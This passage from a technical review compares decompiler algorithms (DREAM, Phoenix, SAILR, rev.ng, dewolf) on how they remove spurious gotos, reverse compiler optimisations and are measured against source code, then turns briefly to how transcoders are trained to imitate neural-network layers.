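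In the version with a `goto`, nothing tests `a1` after block 3, so execution continues to block 5 whatever value `a1` holds. In DREAM's version, the choice between blocks 4 and 5 depends on the current value of `a1`, which the edit has changed. The graph has an edge from block 3 to block 5, so the version with the `goto` responds to the edit as the binary would respond to the same change.

A version that copies block 5 into both places also prints 1, 3, 5, 6 after this edit. It differs from the others if someone edits block 5 itself, because a change to one copy affects only one of the two routes. In the other versions, both routes use the same block 5.

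DREAM would still correctly handle a binary in which block 3 really did change `a1`. Its check for side effects would find the assignment and save the result of the first test in a Boolean variable. DREAM's output is correct for the program it received, but it may not stay correct if someone then edits it. Behavioural equivalence doesn't cover changes to a program's parts, but a replacement model's mechanistic faithfulness depends on how it responds to such changes.

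Behner and colleagues' figure for this example appears to contain two errors. The caption places the harmful change to `a1` in block 2, but the listings show that the change matters in block 3. Both programs test `a1` after block 2 has run, so a change there affects them equally. The second error is in the Binary Ninja listing, which enters the branch with block 2 if `a1 != 1 && a2 != 1`, although the graph requires `||` ("or"). As printed, the listing would give 1, 3, 5, 6 instead of 1, 2, 5, 6 if only the first input equals 1.

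### DREAM's correctness test

Yakdan and colleagues tested DREAM's structuring algorithm on control-flow graphs that they extracted from the Coreutils source code with joern, a tool for analysing C programs. They replaced the original functions with DREAM's versions, compiled the programs and ran the Coreutils test suite. Starting from source code instead of binaries let them test the structuring algorithm separately from the other stages of decompilation, such as type recovery.

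The source contained 1,738 functions and 219 gotos. The researchers left out 208 functions because joern had not parsed them correctly. The other 1,530 contained 129 gotos. DREAM removed all of them, and the rebuilt programs passed every test.

This is good evidence that the algorithm preserves behaviour, although a test suite can try only some of the possible inputs. The functions that joern could not parse also had more complicated control flow, at least by the number of gotos. They made up 12 per cent of the functions but contained 90 of the 219 gotos, about five times as many per function as the rest.

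The 129 gotos that DREAM removed were in the source code, unlike the spurious gotos that a pattern-matching decompiler adds. DREAM preserved the behaviour of the functions that contained them but lost part of the structure their programmers had written. It cannot keep that structure because it outputs only structured statements.

A second experiment started from Coreutils binaries and compared three decompilers on the 1,821 distinct functions that all three could handle. DREAM again produced no gotos, while Hex-Rays produced 2,949 and Phoenix 4,231. Phoenix's goto count is much higher than in its own developers' test because this comparison also included functions that did not recompile. DREAM's output was also the shortest, at about 107,000 lines, against 135,000 for Hex-Rays and 164,000 for Phoenix.

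The source in the correctness test came from a slightly later release of Coreutils, and its functions do not correspond exactly to those in the binaries. Still, it has only 219 gotos in 1,738 functions, while Hex-Rays and Phoenix produced thousands for a similar number of functions, so most of theirs must have been spurious. Because the source does contain some gotos, a decompiler would have to remove the spurious ones and keep those the programmers wrote in order to match it.

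## Undoing the compiler's changes

A decompiler's developers need to know where spurious gotos come from to remove them without removing the programmer's own. Basque and colleagues traced most of the spurious ones to the compiler. An optimising compiler splits, merges and copies blocks to make a program faster or smaller, and the resulting graph may not match any of the decompiler's patterns. Basque and colleagues' structuring algorithm, SAILR, looks for signs of these changes and reverses them, a process they call deoptimization.

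### Tracing 3,002 gotos

The researchers compiled Coreutils with GCC 9.5, a widely used C compiler, at optimisation level `-O2`. They switched off inlining so that each function in the binary corresponded to one in the source. Hex-Rays produced 3,002 gotos in the 1,150 distinct functions they examined.

GCC optimises a program in a series of passes and can save an intermediate file after each one. The researchers took functions that had `goto`s after decompilation but none in the source, and noted by hand where each `goto` appeared. For each function, they did a binary search through the intermediate files until they found the pass that had changed it.

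Next they disabled that pass, recompiled the program and decompiled it again. If the `goto` was still there, they repeated the search and disabled another pass. They treated passes that had to be disabled together as a single cause. They could disable some passes only with undocumented options meant for GCC's developers.

The researchers found nine causes. Three of them duplicate statements, three condense several copies of a statement into one, and three do neither. The table lists the causes in the order the researchers disabled them, and each row also has the causes above it disabled.

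| Cause | Effect | What GCC does | Gotos left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing disabled | | | 3,002 |
| Jump threading | Duplicates | Skips a test that an earlier test has already settled | 2,121 |
| Common subexpression elimination | Condenses | Keeps one copy of a repeated expression and jumps to it | 1,790 |
| Switch conversion | Condenses | Simplifies a `switch` whose cases only assign values | 1,765 |
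| Cross jumping | Condenses | Keeps one copy of repeated code and jumps to it | 1,046 |
| Cache reordering | Duplicates | Groups blocks that are likely to run together | 708 |
| Loop header optimisation | Duplicates | Moves a test so that a loop does not repeat it needlessly | 629 |
| Built-in inlining | Other | Replaces calls such as `strcmp` with specialised code | 602 |
| Switch lowering | Other | Breaks a `switch` into tests and smaller tables | Not disabled |
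| Non-returning functions | Other | Omits the path back from calls such as `exit` | Not disabled |

Disabling the six optimisations that duplicate or condense statements removed about four in five of the gotos. It is less certain how many gotos each one caused, because optimisations interact. For example, cross jumping might have accounted for a different number if the researchers had disabled it before jump threading.

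GCC applies some of these transformations even at `-O0`, the level meant for unoptimised code. Basque and colleagues attribute about 17 per cent of spurious gotos to them.

The researchers chose Hex-Rays because they assumed it did only basic pattern matching. They later found that it seemed to have more patterns than other decompilers, so a simpler tool might have given a different mix of causes. They saw no sign that Hex-Rays reversed duplication or condensing.

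### Jump threading

Basque and colleagues illustrate jump threading with a function that takes two arguments. In slightly simplified form, it is:

```c
void foo(int a, int b) {
    if (a && b)
        print(1);
    print(2);
    if (b)
        print(3);
    finish();
}
```

If `a` and `b` are both true, the later test of `b` is bound to succeed. GCC therefore gives this case its own path, which skips the test. The path still has to include the second print, so GCC copies it. Written as C, the optimised function looks like this:

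```c
void foo(int a, int b) {
    if (a && b) {
        print(1);
        print(2);
        goto third;
    }
    print(2);
    if (b) {
third:
        print(3);
    }
    finish();
}
```

A pattern-matching decompiler keeps this `goto` because execution can enter the last `if` from two places. DREAM's method would remove the `goto` but keep both copies of the second print. The condition `a && b` guards one copy, its opposite guards the other, and the condition for the third print simplifies to `b`:

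```c
if (a && b) {
    print(1);
    print(2);
} else {
    print(2);
}
if (b)
    print(3);
```

To recover the source, a decompiler has to merge the copies. SAILR first looks for pairs of statements in the same region that read and write the same locations. Two calls match if they invoke the same function with arguments from the same locations. It then extends each match to the neighbouring statements as long as those match too. The copies must lead to a common block, and at least one must reach it through a `goto`. The two copies of the second print qualify because both can lead to the third print, one of them through `goto third`.

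SAILR replaces the copies with a single block and redirects to it every path that led to either copy. It then needs a condition after the merged block, so that each path continues as it did before. If `a && b` was true, execution must go to the third print. Otherwise, it must go there only if `b` is true:

```
(a && b) || (!(a && b) && b)   =   b
```

The condition simplifies to `b`, which restores the original function. Testing `b` after the second print is safe because its value cannot have changed since the first test. GCC relied on the same fact when it removed the test.

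Real cases can be harder because GCC may later change one of the copies. Basque and colleagues found an example in `fmt`, a Coreutils program that reflows text to a given width. GCC had duplicated a call that reads the desired width and takes the maximum width as an argument. On one path the maximum still had its initial value of 75, so GCC replaced the variable with 75 in that copy, and the two calls no longer matched.

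SAILR handles this by checking calls that are identical except that one has a variable where the other has a constant. If the variable could only have had that value on the constant's path, SAILR puts the variable back and merges the calls. In Basque and colleagues' slides, the Hex-Rays output for this part of `fmt` has two copies of the call and three gotos. SAILR's output has one call and no gotos, and its structure matches the source except that the branches of one `if` are swapped.

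### Cross jumping

Cross jumping removes repeated code instead of adding it. A common case, which Basque and colleagues also use as their example, is a function that returns the same error value from several places:

```c
int check(int key, int code) {
    if (!key)
        return -1;
    print(1);
    if (!code)
        return -1;
    print(2);
    return 1;
}
```

GCC keeps one copy of the code for failure and one `return`:

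```c
int check(int key, int code) {
    int result;
    if (!key)
        goto fail;
    print(1);
    if (!code) {
fail:
        result = -1;
        goto done;
    }
    print(2);
    result = 1;
done:
    return result;
}
```

SAILR reverses this by copying code. It copies the block a `goto` leads to and the blocks after it, for as long as each has only one successor. In the example, the code at `fail` sets `result` to -1 and then returns, so copying it gives the first `if` its own `return -1`. Copying always removes the `goto` if the copied code exits the function. Otherwise the `goto` may remain, but the new graph may be easier for SAILR's other rules to match.

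C programmers often write a `goto` to a `cleanup` label at the end of a function, and in the control-flow graph this can look like cross jumping. Copying the code at the label every time would remove gotos that were in the source. SAILR therefore limits how much code it copies for jumps to the end of a function. The SAILR paper describes this limit as arbitrary, so SAILR may remove some gotos that a programmer wrote and keep some that GCC introduced.

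### Restoring a switch

A decompiler needs a separate rule to recover a lowered `switch`. Depending on how close together the case numbers are, GCC may use a jump table, a tree of comparisons, or tests on individual bits. It may also split one `switch` into groups of cases and compile each group differently. If some cases continue into the next, the decompiler usually cannot turn a tree of comparisons into a plain chain of `if` and `else` statements.

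To find a lowered `switch`, SAILR looks for a cascade of tests that all compare the same variable with constants and either lead to a common block or leave the function early. A `goto` among the tests makes a lowered `switch` more likely but is not required. In one example from the slides, a `switch` on command-line options had nine cases and a default. Hex-Rays produced nested `if` statements with several jumps to the default code, while SAILR recovered a single `switch` with all nine cases.

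SAILR also has a rule for joining the parts of a divided `switch`, but it failed on Behner and colleagues' example from the section on pattern matching, where it left the case for 125 separate from the rest.

### Structuring and deoptimizing in turn

SAILR uses gotos to decide where to look for optimisations, but it has to structure a function once before it can know where the gotos are. It therefore repeats four passes until the result stops changing:

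1. **Region identification** uses an algorithm based on DREAM's to find parts of the graph with one entry and one exit, which may contain smaller regions.
2. **Schema matching** compares each region with known patterns and, like Phoenix, removes an edge if nothing matches.
3. **Region simplification** removes redundant edges and blocks.
4. **Deoptimization** searches around the gotos and edits the graph wherever a rule applies.

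SAILR starts each round from the edited graph because optimisations build on one another, and reversing one may reveal the next. Within a round, it copies blocks after applying the other rules that look for gotos. If it copied them earlier, it could later duplicate blocks it had just merged.

According to the documentation of angr, the open-source binary analysis platform that includes SAILR, SAILR can deoptimise code only because it structures the graph repeatedly. It also has a more advanced rule than Phoenix for choosing which edge to remove. This choice affects the position of a `goto` and determines where SAILR looks for an optimisation to reverse.

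On 1,272 Coreutils functions, SAILR took 6,670 seconds in total, while a version of Phoenix in the same decompiler took 2,735. Basque and colleagues attribute the extra time to a simple implementation of the search for duplicated statements, which they expect to improve.

### Calls that never return and missing patterns

Some spurious gotos arise because the decompiler has built the wrong graph. For example, a program may report a problem and stop:

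```c
if (!file)
    error(1, 0, "cannot open file");
read_file();
```

The library function `error` returns if its first argument is 0 and otherwise ends the program. In this code the argument is 1, so GCC generates no path from the call to the code that follows it. The next instructions in memory may belong to an unrelated part of the function. A decompiler that assumes every call returns will add an edge from the call to those instructions, and may then need a `goto` for a jump that can never happen.

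A list of non-returning functions would be enough for `exit`, but `error` returns on some calls and not others. SAILR therefore checks the first argument of each call to `error`.

The researchers also added three patterns that most of the decompilers they tested lacked:

- The first covers compound conditions such as `key && code`, which Hex-Rays and Ghidra already handled but Phoenix did not.
- Another covers C's comma operator, which lets a loop run some statements before it evaluates its condition.
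- The third covers loops that contain a branch with two opposite conditions, which SAILR can write as an `if` with a `break`.

In a test on 953 Coreutils functions, adding these patterns to Phoenix reduced gotos from 1,761 to 1,410. Adding deoptimization reduced them to 666, still far above the 40 in the source.

### Where inversion stops

To reverse an optimisation, a decompiler first has to work out that it took place. The optimised version of the jump-threading example could have a different origin. Suppose a programmer had written the two cases separately:

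```c
if (a && b) {
    print(1);
    print(2);
    print(3);
} else {
    print(2);
    if (b)
        print(3);
}
finish();
```

The programmer wrote the second print twice, so jump threading did not create the copy. Cross jumping could then merge the two copies of the third print, producing the same graph as the jump-threaded version of the original function. SAILR tries merging before copying, so it would merge the second prints and recover the wrong source. Its output would look natural and behave correctly, and no one could detect the mistake from the graph.

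Basque and colleagues found that SAILR sometimes merged blocks that GCC had never duplicated. These mistaken merges were one of three causes they found for the gotos that SAILR failed to remove. The other two were that SAILR removed the wrong edge during structuring, so it could not apply its rules in the right place, and that angr did not recognise that a call never returns.

They propose that SAILR could try several combinations of edges and merges. It would then need a way to choose the best result without the source. Counting gotos would not help with the two possible sources of `foo`, since neither contains any.

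The researchers call some structuring choices "ultimately undecidable", such as whether a block belongs to the body of a loop. Behner and colleagues likewise conclude that an algorithm cannot make this choice optimally from the function alone.

SAILR can also miss an optimisation that leaves no `goto`. Several duplicating and condensing steps can combine to produce a graph that happens to match a known pattern. The decompiled code then differs from the source but has no gotos, which most of SAILR's rules need to guide their search. Basque and colleagues say this is rare.

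The rules also depend on the compiler. The researchers derived them from GCC 9.5 and studied mainly 64-bit x86 programs for Linux. They found similar optimisations in LLVM, which the Clang compiler uses, and SAILR also reduced gotos in code from Clang and other versions of GCC. Other compilers and processors may introduce gotos in new ways, and someone would then have to repeat the tracing and write more rules.

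The evidence that SAILR preserves behaviour is weaker than the evidence for Phoenix or DREAM, whose developers recompiled programs and ran test suites. Basque and colleagues checked only a small sample of SAILR's output by hand. A wrong merge affects only the structure if it keeps the conditions intact, but an error in the conditions would change what the program does.

### Predicting the source's structure

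Basque and colleagues suggest using machine learning to predict the most likely structure when the graph allows more than one. In 2025, Behner and colleagues knew of no learning method designed specifically for control-flow structuring, although models that translate whole binaries into source code must also do some structuring.

*Decoupling is a Necessity* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents ReSource, a system that makes this prediction as a separate step. It uses CodeT5-base, a language model for code, fine-tuned on pairs of decompiled functions and their sources. The model takes a decompiled function and predicts the source's control skeleton, a sequence of keywords and braces such as `if (cond)`, `else` and `for (...)` without the code inside. ReSource puts this skeleton into the prompt of a larger language model, which writes the complete function. The prompt also draws on a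 database of common differences between source and decompiled code.

The training data included code compiled at three optimisation levels and code disguised by four kinds of obfuscation. One of these, control-flow flattening, replaces a function's structure with a loop controlled by a state variable, much like the single-loop form described in the first section. Zhou and colleagues expect the decompiled code's comparisons, jumps and variables to retain clues to the original layout.

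ReSource was tested on 700 functions kept out of its training data and database. The control-flow similarity score compares the order of control keywords in the recovered code and the source, with 1 meaning a perfect match. ReSource averaged 0.72, the same as FidelityGPT, an earlier tool that uses a language model to correct decompiled code. On flattened code, both scored 0.67.

The skeleton did help in another test, in which the researchers used each recovered function to search for its source among 10,853 candidates. They counted a search as successful if the source was among the first five results:

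| Version of ReSource | All code | Flattened code |
|---|---|---|
| Neither skeleton nor database | 76% | 67% |
| Database only | 81% | 81% |
| Skeleton only | 81% | 86% |
| Both | 83% | 84% |

For flattened code, adding the skeleton alone raised the success rate by 19 percentage points. But a recovered function can be similar enough to its source to be matched with it and still have different control flow. Zhou and colleagues also did not check that the recovered functions behaved like the originals, because a function taken out of its program often lacks the definitions it needs to run.

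A predictor can use evidence from the binary to distinguish two sources if they leave different traces there. But `check_joined` and `check_nested`, the two door-opening functions from the first section, can compile to identical code. The predictor then receives the same input for both and has no basis for distinguishing them. Suppose 70 of every 100 functions with this binary form came from source code that used `&&`. The most accurate predictor would predict `&&` every time and be wrong about the other 30.

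The predictor would favor `&&` because of the code it was trained on. If most of that code used nested `if` statements instead, the predictor could favor `check_nested` for the same binary.

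## Measuring closeness to the source apart from correctness

Which decompiler looks best depends on what researchers measure. Passing the original program's tests is evidence that decompiled code behaves like the original, but it does not show whether the code is organised like the source. Researchers have measured organisation by counting gotos, lines or paths, and more recently by comparing control-flow graphs. Basque and colleagues use one small function to show how much these measures conflict.

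### Four versions of one function

They adapted the function, `schedule_job`, from the job scheduler of the Linux kernel. In the slightly simplified version below, `early` stands for a comparison and `finish()` for three closing statements:

```c
if (needs_next && fast_job) {
    complete_job();
    if (early)
        goto cleanup;
    next_job();
}
refresh_jobs();
if (fast_job)
    fast_unlock();
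cleanup:
finish();
```

GCC applies jump threading here, copying `refresh_jobs()` into the first branch so that it can skip the second test of `fast_job`. Phoenix's output keeps the result:

```c
if (needs_next && fast_job) {
    complete_job();
    if (early)
        goto cleanup;
    next_job();
    refresh_jobs();
    goto unlock;
}
refresh_jobs();
if (!fast_job)
    goto cleanup;
unlock:
fast_unlock();
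cleanup:
finish();
```

DREAM removes every `goto` and repeats conditions instead:

```c
if (needs_next && fast_job) {
    complete_job();
    if (!early) {
        next_job();
        refresh_jobs();
    }
}
if (!needs_next || !fast_job)
    refresh_jobs();
if (fast_job && (!needs_next || !early))
    fast_unlock();
finish();
```

SAILR merges the two copies of `refresh_jobs()` and recovers the structure of the source, including its `goto`. Basque and colleagues scored the full versions on five measures. GED is graph edit distance, and CFGED is their own estimate of it:

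| Measure | Source | DREAM | Phoenix | SAILR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gotos | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Lines of code | 19 | 16 | 19 | 15 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 4 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| GED | 0 | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| CFGED | 0 | 38 | 2 | 0 |

### Passing tests

All four versions call the same functions in the same order on every input, so no test of their behaviour can distinguish them. *Decompile-Bench* (2025), a collection of binary functions paired with their source, defines a decompiled function as re-executable if it behaves like its source on every input, but checks this with a finite set of unit tests.

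The control-flow checker described in the first section would probably reject DREAM's version, even though it is correct, because DREAM tests `needs_next` again after calling `complete_job()`. A checker that treats actions as opaque symbols must allow that the call may have changed the test's result.

Correctness and closeness need separate tests because code can also be close to its source and wrong. If a decompiler swapped the calls to `open_door` and `sound_alarm` in `check_joined`, the graph would keep its shape, but the door would open for people without a key.

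### Gotos, lines and paths

By goto count alone, DREAM's version of `schedule_job` is the best of the four, better even than the source. Comparing a decompiler's count with the source's is more informative, but totals can still mislead. Basque and colleagues compiled 5,752 functions, whose source contained 1,000 gotos, at several optimisation levels. At `-O0`, SAILR produced 426 gotos and Hex-Rays 652, so SAILR must have lost at least 574 of the programmers' gotos. At `-O1`, SAILR produced 1,148, which is close to the source's total but does not show how many of them correspond to gotos in the source.

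The number of lines in a program depends on much besides control flow. SAILR's version of `schedule_job` is four lines shorter than the source, although the two have the same structure. A decompiler can also shorten its output by folding several expressions into one, without changing any branch or loop.

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of edges in the control-flow graph, minus the number of blocks, plus two. Phoenix's version has one edge in a different place from the source but the same number of edges and blocks, so the two get the same score. The printed scores seem to follow two different counting rules. DREAM's score of 9 comes from counting each part of a compound condition as a separate test. By that rule, the other three versions would still tie, but at 5 instead of 4.

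A stronger objection, from Enders and colleagues, is that the measure can reward copied code. Suppose two paths lead to a block with one successor, and a decompiler gives each path its own copy. The graph gains one block and one edge, so its complexity stays the same however long the block is. If the block has no successor, the graph gains only a block, and its complexity falls by one. rev.ng's developers used this measure to evaluate combing, which works by copying blocks.

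### Graph edit distance

Graph edit distance is the smallest number of changes to nodes and edges that turns one graph into another. Basque and colleagues use it to compare the graphs of the decompiled code and the source. Phoenix's output has a distance of 2. In the source, an edge leads from the block with `next_job()` to the block that refreshes the jobs and tests `fast_job`. In Phoenix's output, the edge leads straight to `fast_unlock()` instead. Deleting one edge and adding the other makes the graphs match.

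Two other differences do not increase the distance. Phoenix's second copy of `refresh_jobs()` sits inside an existing block, and the distance ignores what blocks contain. Phoenix also outputs a spurious `goto`, in `if (!fast_job) goto cleanup;`, where the source has an ordinary `if` around `fast_unlock()`, but both forms produce the same edges.

The distance therefore compares only one part of the source's structure, its graph. `check_joined` and `check_nested` have a distance of 0 when each part of a compound condition is drawn as its own test, although one has an `else` and the other an early `return`. A low score shows that a decompiler has undone the compiler's changes to the graph, but the decompiler may still have chosen different statements from the programmer's.

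*Echo* (2026), which presents a machine-learning decompiler, uses a version of the measure that accounts for the size of both graphs. The source's graph is the one the Clang compiler builds before optimising. Among the systems compared with Echo, the language model GPT-5.6 produced code whose control flow was closest to the source's. The similarity fell when the researchers also gave the model Ghidra's output. They attribute the drop to Ghidra mostly recovering the optimised control flow.

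Computing an exact edit distance is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as graphs grow. Basque and colleagues found it too slow for most graphs with more than 12 nodes. Existing estimates gave much higher values and rarely returned 0 even for identical graphs. CFGED instead splits the problem into smaller ones:

1. It finds an innermost region in each graph, with one entry and one exit, that starts at the same place in the program. Addresses recorded during compilation link the lines of decompiled code to lines of the source.
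2. It computes the exact distance between the two regions, or an estimate if they are too large, and adds any differences in the edges that leave them.
3. It collapses each region to a single node and repeats the process on what remains.

The total is the CFGED. In the paper's worked example, the first round adds 2 for differences inside the regions and 2 for differences where they join the rest of the graph. The second round adds 3, for a total of 7, which is also the exact distance.

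The researchers validated CFGED on 506 Coreutils functions with fewer than 12 nodes. It never fell below the exact distance and matched it for 64 per cent of the functions. It can still be far off on a small graph. For DREAM's version of `schedule_job`, it gives 38, but the exact distance is 21.

### The comparison on Debian packages

For their main test, Basque and colleagues randomly picked 26 of the 50 most popular packages in Debian, a Linux distribution. They compiled the packages with GCC 9.5 at `-O2`, with inlining switched off, and kept the 7,355 functions that every decompiler and their own measuring tools could process. The table gives raw counts because the paper's percentages for DREAM's Boolean operators and rev.ng's calls do not match the counts.

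| Version | Gotos | Boolean operators | Function calls | Mean CFGED | Median CFGED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1,367 | 6,180 | 53,995 | 0 | 0 |
| SAILR | 2,673 | 3,980 | 52,558 | 22.64 | 8 |
| Hex-Rays | 6,115 | 4,279 | 52,508 | 22.52 | 8 |
| Ghidra | 6,575 | 4,850 | 53,202 | 25.50 | 7 |
| Phoenix | 8,497 | 2,685 | 51,167 | 22.64 | 8 |
| DREAM | 0 | 43,661 | 51,204 | 45.99 | 10 |
| rev.ng | 0 | 2,003 | 166,798 | 71.29 | 8 |

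DREAM and rev.ng removed all the gotos, including those in the source, but added code elsewhere. DREAM's output had seven times as many Boolean operators as the source because DREAM repeats conditions. It had slightly fewer calls than the source, so DREAM did not remove gotos by copying blocks. rev.ng copied blocks instead, and its output had three times as many calls as the source and a third as many Boolean operators.

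Most functions show little of this. DREAM's mean CFGED is twice that of Hex-Rays, but its median is 10, compared with 8 for both Hex-Rays and rev.ng. The median number of calls is 3 in both the source and rev.ng's output, so nearly all of rev.ng's 112,803 extra calls must be in the half of its functions with the most calls. An analyst who opened a function at random would often find no great difference between the decompilers, but in some functions could find the same code copied many times.

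Compiler optimisation makes the difference larger. In the test on 5,752 functions, DREAM's mean CFGED rose from 24.05 at `-O0` to 40.71 at `-O3`, while SAILR's rose only from 16.03 to 20.08.

SAILR produced fewer than half as many gotos as Hex-Rays, but its distance from the source, measured by CFGED, was 0.5 per cent higher. Phoenix produced more than three times as many gotos as SAILR and had the same mean distance. Basque and colleagues conclude that SAILR removes gotos without damaging the structure. This is reasonable, but the distances do not show that SAILR's output is closer to the source than that of Hex-Rays.

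The researchers' test of SAILR's individual parts raises the same doubt. They claim that reducing gotos and CFGED requires both deoptimization and the added patterns. On Coreutils, deoptimization more than halved the gotos but slightly increased total CFGED, from 40,384 to 40,489.

The way CFGED treats gotos probably explains part of this. Writing an edge as a `goto` instead of a structured statement leaves the graph unchanged, so Hex-Rays, Phoenix and SAILR may have similar scores because they start from similar graphs, however many gotos they write. Deoptimization does change the graph, but a mistaken merge can add as much distance as a correct one removes.

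On 802 functions from the Linux kernel, the decompilers ranked differently by goto count than by CFGED. The source had 120 gotos. SAILR came closest with 136, while Ghidra produced 352. But Ghidra had the lowest total CFGED of the six decompilers, 18,576 against SAILR's 19,096.

### Limits of the comparison

Basque and colleagues reimplemented the Phoenix, DREAM and rev.ng algorithms in angr, the platform that also runs SAILR. They did so because Phoenix's developers had not released its source code, DREAM's published code would not build, and the available version of rev.ng crashed on most of Coreutils. The advantage is that all four algorithms start from the same recovered graphs, so differences in other stages of decompilation matter less. But the developers of SAILR, a competing algorithm, wrote the versions of DREAM and rev.ng that did badly.

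The number of Boolean operators in DREAM's output depends especially on how well the decompiler simplifies conditions. Finding the shortest form of a condition is NP-hard, and Basque and colleagues report that DREAM cannot reliably make conditions with more than about six parts as simple as they are in the source. A better simplifier would lower the count without changing the structuring algorithm.

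The comparison also provides little evidence about correctness, because the researchers checked it only by hand on a small sample. They argue that recompilable output is a separate goal from good structure. But a structuring error that changed what a function does could go unnoticed, and might even lower the function's CFGED.

CFGED is least reliable on large functions. On one large graph it gave 306 when the exact distance was 4. The validation covered only functions with fewer than 12 nodes, while the mean in the Debian test depends heavily on a minority of functions with very high scores. Some of the gap between DREAM or rev.ng and the others may therefore be estimation error. The counts of Boolean operators and calls, which do not rely on CFGED, also show that both algorithms added a great deal of code.

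CFGED often remained high even where SAILR reversed every optimisation that had caused a `goto`. Basque and colleagues attribute this to the estimate itself and to the measure's sensitivity to choices that cannot be determined from the binary.

### The source or the reader as the standard

Basque and colleagues treat the source as the standard because they assume that code in a popular, well-maintained project implements its logic well, so decompiled code with a similar structure should also be good. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra criticised gotos in 1968 as a sign of poor programming. Basque and colleagues think earlier researchers were wrong to apply this criticism, which was meant for programmers, to decompilers. Version 6.1 of the Linux kernel contains 3,754 gotos, and an analyst may want to see where a programmer used one, for example to handle an error.

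The researchers also associate a low edit distance with code that is easier to understand. Their evidence comes from Decomperson, a study in which people wrote C by hand and tried to make it compile to a given binary. For 30 participants working on one small challenge, the average distance to the source fell with successive attempts. This supports edit distance as a measure of closeness to the source, but it does not show that readers understand the closer versions faster.

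The assumption about good code is also weaker for malware, whose authors may have written it badly or disguised it on purpose. When Basque and colleagues decompiled 54 functions from the SpyEye malware, they had no source to compare with, so they used general readability measures. Five of the six decompilers produced no gotos, and lines of code ranged from 878 for Hex-Rays to 2,186 for rev.ng. The researchers caution that such figures may not reflect closeness to the source.

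Other researchers study the people who use decompilers. According to Abusabha and Hwang, the user study that accompanied DREAM++, a later version of DREAM, measured how many reverse-engineering tasks participants solved, how long they took and how many errors they made. These measures address understanding directly. But DREAM++ also simplifies expressions and gives variables more descriptive names, so better results with it would not show that its control structure was responsible.

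The three surveys on dewolf used different material and asked different questions:

| Survey | Complete responses | Median time | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 37 | 75 minutes | A short recursive function, decompiled by one of three tools |
| April 2021 | 44 | 35 minutes | dewolf's output for a function that generates internet domain names, as some malware does |
| October 2021 | 54 | 38 minutes | Three tools' output for a function that converts binary numbers to hexadecimal |

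In the first survey, Enders and colleagues randomly gave each participant output from Ghidra, Hex-Rays or their own reimplementation of DREAM++. They gave variables and functions the same kinds of names in all three, so that nobody could recognise the tool. Participants answered questions about what the function returned, and the researchers found no serious differences between the tools. When asked about their preferences, participants agreed that they disliked deep nesting but were divided about gotos.

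The second survey tested whether people could understand dewolf's output. More than 60 per cent of participants recognised the function's purpose, and slightly over 70 per cent answered at least half of the detailed questions correctly. They saw only dewolf's output for these questions, so the scores cannot show whether they would have done better with another decompiler.

In the third survey, participants saw all three outputs under pseudonyms and ranked them. Fifty-three people (83 per cent) ranked dewolf first, 70 per cent ranked Hex-Rays second, and 81 per cent ranked Ghidra last. These percentages imply about 64 rankings, so they probably include some people who did not finish the survey.

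Participants often praised dewolf for recovering a `switch` where the other tools had produced deeper nesting. The source also had a `switch` there, so in this respect the output they preferred was the closest to the source. They also liked the absence of unnecessary type conversions, which is unrelated to control flow. Basque and colleagues could accept the survey team's conclusion that decompilers need not follow the machine code's structure, because SAILR also departs from that structure to recover the source's.

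The two standards can give different results, as another part of the third survey shows. Participants chose between equivalent versions of a function. One had a complicated structure, others contained copied code, and another moved part of the code into a new function. Depending on the scenario, most preferred the version with the new function. If the programmer had written no such function, a measure of closeness to the source would penalize that version. The question recorded participants' preferences but did not test which version they understood best.

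Behner and colleagues, who also worked on dewolf, likewise judge structure by how much work it makes for an analyst. They think that copying a `return` probably does no harm and that repeating a simple condition can make code easier to read, but that copying an entire loop could add substantially to the analyst's work.

Some recent benchmarks combine readability with closeness to the source. *Decompile-Bench* counts the character edits needed to turn decompiled code into its source, and notes that researchers often use this measure to assess readability. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026) shows judges both versions and asks how far the decompiled code recovers the meaning and readable structure of the source. Under either method, code that is clearer than its source but organised differently could get a lower readability score.

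A measure called R2I avoids this by not using the source. Abusabha and Hwang explain that it scores decompiled code on 31 features of its syntax, with weights based partly on surveys of reverse engineers. Its scores correlate with people's judgements, but analysts with different experience or tasks might choose different weights. Enders and colleagues found so much variation in participants' preferences that they consider readability purely subjective and recommend letting users configure a decompiler's output. The source gives researchers a fixed target for automatic checks across thousands of functions, even if some readers would prefer a different version.

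## Single-layer transcoders that imitate a layer by another route

Unlike an analyst who has only a program's binary, researchers who study a neural network can read every weight of the original. But they usually train a transcoder using only a layer's inputs and outputs, so the transcoder may compute the same outputs in a different way from the layer.

### What the training loss measures

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, set out the basic design in 2024. Their transcoder imitates one multilayer perceptron (MLP) in two steps:

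```
z(x)  = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec
```

Here `x` is the list of numbers that enters the MLP. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each entry of `z(x)` is the activation of one feature. The feature's row in `W_enc`, its encoder vector, determines how strongly it activates on a given input. The feature adds its column in `W_dec`, its decoder vector, to the output in proportion to its activation. The two `b` terms are constants.

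Training adjusts the weights and constants to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

```
L(x) = ||MLP(x) - TC(x)||²  +  λ ||z(x)||₁
```

The first term is the output error, the sum of the squared differences between the MLP's output and the transcoder's. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all the activations multiplied by a number λ that the researchers choose. If two transcoders give the same outputs on the training data, the one with less total activation has the lower loss. Neither term depends on how the MLP computes its output. The sparsity penalty favours a tidy form, much like DREAM's rule against gotos.

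Later designs enforce sparsity differently. Ameisen and colleagues' penalty levels off as an activation grows, so it comes closer to counting active features. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses TopK transcoders, which keep only a fixed number of the largest activations. Each one replaces an MLP in the language model Llama 3.1 8B and has 131,072 features for an input of 4,096 numbers. These changes affect how many features are active, but the loss still has no term for the layer's mechanism.

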